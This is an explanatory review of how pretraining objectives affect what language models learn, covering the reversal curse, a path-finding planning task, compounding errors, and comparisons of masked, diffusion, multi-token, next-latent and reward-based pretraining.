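Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They worded each fact 30 ways, always with the description before the name. The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when a new prompt gave the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when a prompt gave the name. They also trained it on facts with the name first. When they then prompted it with the description, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one, and larger models did no better.

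However, a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt. If the prompt says that Hawthorne composed a piece, the model can evidently infer that the piece is by Hawthorne. It has trouble reversing facts that were stored in its weights during training.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is because each training update is "myopic". Training on the sentence about Hawthorne raises the probability of his name after the description. The loss on that sentence doesn't depend on how well the model would predict the description from his name, so minimizing it doesn't require the model to learn the fact in that direction too. The chain rule doesn't guarantee that it will, because the reversed sentence is a different text, and a model can predict the original perfectly without assigning any particular probability to the reversed one.

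GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues took the pairs it had got right and gave it the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Selecting pairs that GPT-4 knew in one direction makes the gap look larger. But base models from the Llama-1 family, which were not used to select the pairs, were also much better at naming the parent from the celebrity than the reverse, so post-training is unlikely to be the whole cause.

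Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, found that the gap between the two directions nearly disappears when both orders are in the training data, and that the models had not failed to understand inverse relations.

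The objective doesn't make the failure inevitable either. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept next-token training and the network's design but added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These contain no information about who is married to whom, yet they raised a small model's accuracy on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute the change to the inductive bias of gradient descent. In a simplified one-layer network, they proved that training on facts in one order gives every possible answer to the reversed question the same score. With the added statements, the right answer scores highest.

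Changing the training objective is only a partial fix. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that training models to fill in hidden words helps only if the hidden words sometimes include the name that would answer the reversed question. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

Recent models still have this gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the original text than on questions that followed it, but in multiple-choice tests they had no more trouble with reversed questions. Written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped especially with reversed questions.

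Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to recall it. This is compatible with the models storing each fact in only one direction. Suppose a model has learned that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and is asked which band played its first gig there. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether it matches. A reasoning model can list bands itself and check each one the same way.

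The reversal curse therefore seems to come from a combination of the objective, the order of facts in the data and the learner's inductive bias. It limits how well a model can use a fact to answer a new question, but it is not a failure to understand what the fact implies, since models can work that out when the fact is in the prompt. People also find it harder to recall things such as the alphabet backwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as extreme as the one in their fine-tuning experiment. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns that some reversals would be mistakes. For example, a model that learns that a dog is an animal should not conclude that any animal is a dog.

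### A path-finding task

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish two ways a next-token predictor can fail. It may make a mistake while generating text and then have to continue from it. Such a model may still have learned good predictions, which a program that checks its output and backtracks could use. But a model may also learn a bad rule during training, because teacher forcing always supplies the correct previous tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple task to show how this could happen.

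Suppose two paths lead from node 7. One runs 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and the other runs 7 → 5 → 1 → 8. The prompt lists the six links in random order and asks for the path from 7 to 4, so the correct answer is "7 3 9 4".

During training, the model predicts the 9 after seeing "7 3", so it only has to find the link that starts at 3 and copy the other end. It can get the 4 in the same way. Only the 3 is hard, because two links start at 7. To choose between them, the model has to work backwards from 4 to 9 and from 9 to 3 before it writes anything.

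Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Training finds this rule quickly. The later tokens then have almost no loss, so training on them no longer helps the model learn to search for a path. The first choice still has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, but that loss doesn't fall until the whole backward search works. If a model could choose among ten operations at each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations would improve on guessing, and the loss from the others wouldn't indicate how to reach it.

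The networks learned from 200,000 graphs and were tested on graphs of the same shape. The networks found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five. This was true of transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and of Mamba, a different kind of network, so the design of transformers is not the main cause. When given a random first node, most of the networks followed that path to its end almost every time, as expected if they were using the copying rule.

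Training the networks to write the path backwards solved the problem, because only one link leads into each node. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct answer during training, so that a network had to predict the whole path from the list of links. With this "teacherless" training, the networks usually failed to fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to choose the right path.

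Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found a milder remedy, predicting one extra token at each step. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, this raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, although the trained model still generated one token at a time. They proved that, in a simplified version of the task, the extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the goal, which lets the second layer find the node that leads to it. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that a next-token model still does no better than chance on the task, while several models trained with another objective solve it.

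Two results suggest that next-token training can teach a model to look ahead. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary next-token training began to work when every node on the path had a branch, so that copying was never enough. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the original task learnable with small changes to the training examples. For example, the prompt could name a random node on the path instead of always naming the end, or the graphs could vary in size. The easier examples then teach the model parts of the search that it needs for the harder ones. Frydenlund concludes that the failure comes from how the task is set up, not from next-token prediction, but he reports that none of his methods worked well on larger graphs.

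Networks can also do the search if the graph is in their weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes networks that learned a single graph with 10,000 paths. They saw 75% of the paths in training and predicted the rest with up to 100% accuracy, though a random first step would be right one time in 10,000. This is the opposite of the reversal curse, where models have trouble with facts in their weights but not with facts in the prompt.

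The failure is therefore best explained by teacher forcing combined with examples in which nearly every token is easy to copy. The networks never learned how to make the first choice, so they failed to learn the task rather than slipping while carrying it out. How often this happens with ordinary text is unclear. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that models trained on novels would learn to write contrived endings instead of planning a plot, but they did not test this. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line, which shows that a large model can look ahead, though post-training may have helped. Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 can also write out a search backward from the goal before they answer, and the task is easy in that direction.

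### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2023 that language models are doomed to fail at long outputs because mistakes add up during generation. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that n tokens are all right is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, a model would get all of the first 100 tokens right 37% of the time and all of the first 200 right 13% of the time. It would get all of the first 10,000 right about once in 10^44 attempts.

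The common reply that errors aren't independent is true, but it doesn't answer the argument by itself. By the chain rule, the formula is exact if e is the chance of a mistake when everything so far is right, and if that chance stays constant. The better reply is that the chance may fall as the text gets longer. If it began at 1% and halved every 100 tokens, the probability of a perfect text would stay above about 13%, however long the text was.

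Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that something like this happens, because only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. They call these key tokens and expect errors on the rest to become rare as the context grows. But concentrating errors in a few tokens isn't enough to make a long text likely to be error-free. If a 1,000-token text had an average error rate of 1% and all the errors fell on 90 key tokens, each key token would be wrong 11% of the time, and the chance of a perfect text would still be about 1 in 40,000. Their argument also depends on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the text. They present this as a hypothesis and have not yet fitted their model to data.

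LeCun's argument also assumes that a mistake is permanent. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step of its reasoning and, once wrong, a 20% chance at each later step of noticing and getting back on track. In the long run, it will be on track about 95% of the time (0.20/(0.20 + 0.01)). Sampling several answers and taking the most common one also helps if the mistakes differ between attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on a set of mathematics word problems.

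Correction has limits, though. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that models reliably fix an error that seems to come from someone else but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. Errors can also lead to more errors. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models were more accurate on the last digit of an answer when the earlier digits were correct, possibly because a model treats a wrong start as a sign that the text contains mistakes and continues accordingly. Karvonen's chess network similarly seemed to predict weak moves after random ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula in which each error makes later ones more likely, but does not estimate by how much.

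Next-token training rewards a model for continuing a bad text badly, so the objective may contribute to this part of the problem. The rest of the compounding error comes from generating text step by step with imperfect predictions, and it would affect any model that generates text this way, whatever its training objective. The long, correct arguments that AI systems produced in 2026 would be practically impossible with a constant 1% error rate and no correction. Long tasks still give a model more chances to go wrong, as they do for people. But a model that can fix a mistake after reading "Wait" already had the knowledge to fix it, and lacked only a reliable habit of checking its own work.

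## What changes when the pretraining objective changes

Predicting one extra token at each step let networks learn the path-finding task, so the objective can affect what a network learns from the same examples. To find out how large this effect is in general, researchers need to change only the objective.

### A fair test

A fair test of pretraining objectives keeps the training text, network and computing budget the same and changes only the objective. In practice, changing the objective usually changes something else too. A next-token model can use only the text before each token, whereas a model that fills in hidden words uses the text on both sides, so its attention has to cover both. A next-token model also gets a loss at every position. A model trained with 30% of the words hidden gets a loss only at those positions, so it receives fewer corrections from the same text.

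Many alternatives to next-token prediction still train the model to predict words. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of masked prediction, in which the model restores hidden words. In "the early bird catches the worm", a masked model might have to restore "bird" from all the other words, while a next-token model has to predict it from "the early" alone. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that idealised versions of the two objectives differ only in the context available for each prediction. Comparing them therefore tests whether it matters that the model predicts from only the earlier words. To test whether prediction itself matters, researchers need another kind of objective, such as judging whether a sentence is correct.

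The order of prediction makes no difference to a perfect predictor. For the source that prints "red wine" 50% of the time, "red paint" 20% and "white paint" 30%, a model that predicts the second word first would give "paint" a probability of 0.5 and "red" a probability of 0.4 given "paint". Multiplying these gives 0.2 for "red paint", the same as predicting from left to right. Differences between real models trained to predict in different orders must therefore come from imperfect learning or limited computation. Mazor's random-looking texts are an extreme case, because a practical predictor can use the seed only if it comes first.

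If models learned much the same things from different objectives, that would seriously weaken arguments that next-token prediction in particular limits understanding. It would not weaken Bender and Koller's argument, which is about training only on text. If the models learned different things, the objective would matter under the conditions tested, but the difference might disappear with more training.

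### Objectives that seem to have nothing to do with language

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT models on the same 2.7 billion tokens with five objectives. In one, the model had to predict a number computed from a hidden word by adding up its character codes, dividing by 5 and taking the remainder. The codes for "dog" are 100, 111 and 103, which add up to 314, so the answer is 4. In another, every hidden word had a random label from 0 to 4, so there was nothing to learn.

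They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and trained probes to read grammatical features from its internal states.

| Objective | GLUE average | Probe: main parts of the sentence | Probe: two words swapped | Probe: singular or plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore hidden words | 79.8 | 76.9% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| Detect shuffled or replaced words | 79.8 | 83.6% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
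| Give the first character of hidden words | 76.7 | 81.1% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| Give the remainder for hidden words | 75.2 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 89.1% |
| Give a random label | 56.4 | 71.4% | 68.9% | 74.3% |

Alajrami and Aletras conclude that the data and the size of the model could matter more than the objective. But the remainder task is masked prediction with a less specific answer, so it isn't surprising that the model learned a lot about language from it. A model can predict the remainder for the hidden word in "The ___ barked at the postman" much better if it has learned that the word is probably "dog". The best possible prediction gives each remainder the total probability of all the words that have it.

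The probes may also have been too easy. In a smaller set of five models, the one trained on random labels scored highest, at 85.7%, on whether a sentence's object was singular or plural. Training on random labels doesn't reward learning grammar, so the probe probably relied on information about the words themselves. Similar probe scores are therefore weak evidence that the models learned the same things.

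The model trained to detect altered words is more informative, because it matched masked prediction on GLUE without having to produce words. It still had to learn which words are likely in a given place. The study didn't test next-token prediction, so it can't show how that objective compares with the five it did test.

### Prediction and feedback in a small language

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared next-token prediction with learning to judge grammar from feedback. They trained small GPT-style networks, each with two hidden layers and about 15 million weights, on an artificial language of 13 words that describes moves in a board game. One network predicted the next token, another judged whether sentences were grammatical and learned from the correct answers, and a third did both. The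 researchers also had 102 adults learn the language over seven days by judging sentences and finding out whether they were right, and scanned the adults' brains on the first day.

All three networks learned their tasks. The prediction network wrote sentences that were both new and grammatical 91% of the time. The feedback network judged new sentences with 100% accuracy, and the combined network scored 96% on writing and 97% on judging. People reached 79% on judging by the last day.

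Yang and colleagues compared the networks' representations by measuring how far apart each network placed every pair of sentences, then correlating those distances between networks. The correlation between the prediction and feedback networks was about 0.08 in each hidden layer. Networks trained on the same objective from different random starting weights had correlations of 0.71 to 0.78, so differences in starting weights alone don't explain the low correlation between objectives.

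The prediction network's representations matched people's brain activity best, even though the people were learning from feedback. A fourth network, trained by rewards, judged sentences with about 96% accuracy, but its representations did not significantly match brain activity. Brain activity related to the feedback network, though, better forecast who would do well on day seven. Adding this activity to a forecast based on people's early answers raised the correlation with their later scores from 0.27 to 0.43, while adding activity related to the prediction network did not significantly improve the forecast.

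The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the prediction network trained only on grammatical sentences while the others also trained on ungrammatical ones. Yang and colleagues doubled the number of grammatical sentences for the prediction network and found the same match with the brain, but the networks still differed in the kind of input they received. The language also has only 1,092 phrases and sentences, so the result may not hold for networks trained on ordinary text.

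A low correlation doesn't show that either network lacked information that the other had. Training a network to judge grammar encourages it to group all the ungrammatical sentences together, while training it to predict words may not. The prediction network might still have represented whether a sentence was grammatical, but less prominently. The experiment is good evidence that training on different tasks can produce very different representations, but it provides little evidence about which task leads to more understanding.

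### Masked words at a larger scale

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion weights on up to 2 trillion tokens. One model in each pair predicted masked words and the other predicted the next token. The two had almost the same training recipe apart from the objective and the direction of attention.

The masked models were better at classifying and retrieving texts. In one classification test, MNLI, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A masked model with 150 million weights scored 89.2% on it, while a next-token model with 400 million scored 88.2%. The next-token models were better on average at generative tasks, but not at every one.

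Extra training on the other objective didn't close these gaps. At 1 billion weights, a masked model that then received next-token training was still more than six points behind on generative tasks. It solved 18.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 32.0% for a model trained only on next tokens. But it scored 37.0% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with the next-token model's 27.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

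Some of the difference may come from the direction of attention. In a next-token model, the internal states for the first sentence of an MNLI pair can't contain anything about the second. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) let all their models attend in both directions during fine-tuning. The masked models still did better at classifying sentences and finding answers in a text, so the direction of attention during fine-tuning isn't the whole explanation. Next-token models did as well or better at labelling individual words, such as names.

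The result also depended on how long the models trained. The next-token models were ahead on classification and question answering for about the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps, and then the masked models overtook them. Weller and colleagues attribute the early lead to next-token models getting more corrections from each text. With a fixed training budget, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got better results by using next-token prediction for the first quarter of training and masked prediction for the rest than by using masked prediction throughout.

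### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models don't have to write from left to right, and they can produce long texts, which masked models like BERT weren't designed to do. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and the network predicts the hidden ones from the rest. To write a reply, the network starts with every token hidden and predicts them all at once. The program keeps some of the predictions, typically the most confident, hides the others again and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

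Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model named LLaDA with 8 billion weights on 2.3 trillion tokens. For comparison, they trained next-token models on the same data and found similar overall performance on six tasks for the same amount of computation. Only the 1-billion-weight models had exactly the same design, and the researchers lacked the resources to train a next-token model to match their largest one. After fine-tuning, LLaDA could follow instructions and hold a conversation over several turns, so these abilities don't depend specifically on next-token prediction.

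LLaDA learns to predict tokens from the text after them as well as before them, so it might avoid the reversal curse. Nie and colleagues tested this with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave each model one line and asked for the next or previous line.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

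LLaDA's scores for the two directions are much closer together, mostly because it scores poorly on the next line. It has the highest score for the previous line, where it beats Qwen2.5 by about 22 poems, but it trails Qwen2.5 by 134 poems on the next line. The three models also had different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The results suggest that diffusion makes recall more even in the two directions, but not that it makes recall better overall.

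Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion weights in *LLaDA2.0*. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an 8-billion-weight model that substantially improves on LLaDA. LLaDA had trailed next-token models such as Qwen2.5, but Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, almost eight times as many as LLaDA, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from the objective.

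### Efficiency and what can be learned

An earlier comparison found that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much computation as a next-token model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) re-examined this figure in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, using about 1,700 models all trained on the same body of text.

| Diffusion model and method of scoring | Computation needed, relative to next-token training |
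|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored in random order | 17.8 times |
| Same model, scored in the order it would use to write | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, improved design | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, improved design | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, improved design | 3.0 times |

Nearly a third of the original gap came from the scoring method. The usual score is only an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss, and it averages over orders that the model would never use in practice. The improvement from smaller blocks is harder to credit to diffusion, because it comes partly from making the objective more like next-token prediction. A block model writes its blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each one, so with blocks of one token it would be a next-token model.

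Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to each kind of model's loss. At a budget of 10^20 arithmetic operations, the curves give a loss of about 2.38 for next-token training and 2.78 for whole-text diffusion, which is a large difference. But the next-token models also had a loss of 2.78 when trained with less computation, and the diffusion models' loss was still falling at the end of the tested range, at a rate similar to that of the next-token models.

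An objective can make learning less efficient without limiting what a model can learn. To show that an objective sets a limit, researchers would have to find something that models trained on it still fail to learn as data and computation increase, and that models trained on another objective do learn. This distinction matters less when the data and computation required grow very quickly with the difficulty of the task. In the path-finding task, ordinary training gave almost no guidance until a network had found the whole backward search, so a longer search could make the solution impractical to learn even though a next-token model could represent it.

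Which objective is more efficient also depends on how much text is available. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* cites studies in which diffusion models outperformed next-token models when both had to train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. One likely reason is that each repetition hides different tokens from a diffusion model, giving it new predictions to make, while a next-token model repeats the same ones.

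### Predicting several tokens

In multi-token prediction, the network predicts tokens further ahead as well as the next one. After "The first person to walk on", it might have to predict both "the" and, without being given "the", the word "Moon". The total loss is

loss = next-token loss + λ × average loss on the extra tokens

where λ sets how much the extra predictions count. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the large models trained this way. Strictly speaking, pretraining on the next token alone no longer describes these models. Developers also use the extra predictions to make models faster, because a model can draft several tokens cheaply and then check them all at once.

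Teoh shows that the correction from an extra prediction has two parts. One pulls the extra prediction towards the next-token prediction that the model makes for the same position after seeing the text in between. The other is a noisy remainder that depends on which token happened to appear at that position. When Teoh removed the remainder from the corrections to most of the network, models with 167 million to 1.2 billion weights predicted the next token better and were more accurate on standard tests. Much of what multi-token prediction teaches a network may therefore be how to prepare for its own later next-token predictions.

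Huang and colleagues found that the extra predictions also helped with harder problems than path-finding, including Countdown. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and it has to plan the last step before it writes the first. With 90, 8, 20 and 50, for example, it can reach 24 by calculating 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 / 30 = 24.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that networks trained to predict several tokens at once may still learn shortcuts that ignore the rules of their environment, so better answers don't show that a network has a better world model.

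### Predicting internal states

LeCun has long argued that systems should predict representations of the world instead of every detail of their input. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one part of the network summarises what is hidden, such as the next few frames of a video, and another part predicts that summary. A model of a windy street then doesn't have to predict the position of every leaf. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that this discards surface appearance and keeps what is useful for planning. It also argues that a model trained to predict video without information about actions learns only what tends to happen, whereas including the actions brings it closer to learning what they cause. That improvement comes from the data, so a token predictor could benefit from it too.

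A network trained to predict summaries can make perfect predictions without learning anything if it gives every input the same summary. Researchers need some way to prevent this, and for text, training the network to predict the actual next token as well can help.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) kept next-token training and added a second task. A small extra network receives the transformer's current internal state and the next token, and predicts the transformer's next internal state. Because this network can't look back at the earlier text, it can succeed only if the current state keeps differences that affect later tokens, such as the one between "0 1" and "1 0" in the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. The researchers proved that a transformer that does both tasks perfectly must have a complete belief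 state at every token, which next-token training alone does not require.

They compared this method, NextLat, with next-token and multi-token training.

| Test | Next token | Several tokens | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes: top prediction is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Taxi routes: valid despite a 75% chance of a detour at each turn | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Taxi routes: same continuation from the same intersection | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
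| Countdown problems solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| General text, 1.3 billion weights: perplexity | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |
| General text, 1.3 billion weights: average benchmark score | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |

The taxi results show that the objective can affect a network's map even when every network's next turn is legal. But more training may have a similar effect. Vafa's random-walk network, trained on the same routes, reached only 74% with this many detours and scored 0.50 for consistency. The next-token network here made six passes through the data instead of one, although its design may also have differed.

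On Countdown, the difference between objectives is large. Networks often reached the last equation unable to get to the target and wrote a false one. Looking further ahead made this less common. On general text, though, the benchmark averages differ by at most about half a point, and next-token training had the lowest perplexity. Perhaps next-token training on ordinary text already teaches a model to look far enough ahead for these benchmarks, which are mostly short multiple-choice questions. Teoh and colleagues suggest that larger models might benefit more. The additional training tasks also require more computation, so the budgets were not strictly equal.

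### Rewards during pretraining

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining, but several groups have tried it on ordinary text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning that leads it to the correct next token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses the next segment of the text as the correct answer.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, let the model write a short chain of thought before predicting a token. The reward is

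reward = log P(actual token | text, thought) − log P(actual token | text)

where a slightly older copy of the model supplies the second probability. If the thought raises the probability of the actual token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. A thought that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward. On average, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss that comes from thinking, so the model is still learning to predict the next token. It just has time to work on the prediction first.

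Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a pretrained model with 1.7 billion weights and gave one copy this training and another ordinary next-token training on the same text. The first copy averaged 36.0% on mathematics and science tests, and the second averaged 30.9%. The first kept an advantage when the researchers equalised the computation by giving ordinary training 35 times as much data. After both copies had the same post-training, the gap shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6.

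A larger model, with 12 billion weights, averaged 57.3% on science tests after practice at reasoning about text, compared with 34.5% for a version that received far more ordinary training instead. After post-training, the lead fell from 22.8 points to 5.6, so ordinary post-training could also provide much of the initial gain. The remaining lead suggests that the practice adds something, but it doesn't show what a model could learn without prediction, because the model had already learned most of what it knew through prediction.

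A cleaner test would be to train a large model from random weights using rewards alone, but this is hardly practical for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained model would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. Shanahan's imagined raters avoided this problem only because there were astronomically many of them. Next-token prediction gives a model a correction at every token from the start, even when its predictions are terrible. Its much greater efficiency helps explain why researchers have compared many ways of predicting text at scale but have tested objectives without prediction mainly in small networks such as Yang's.
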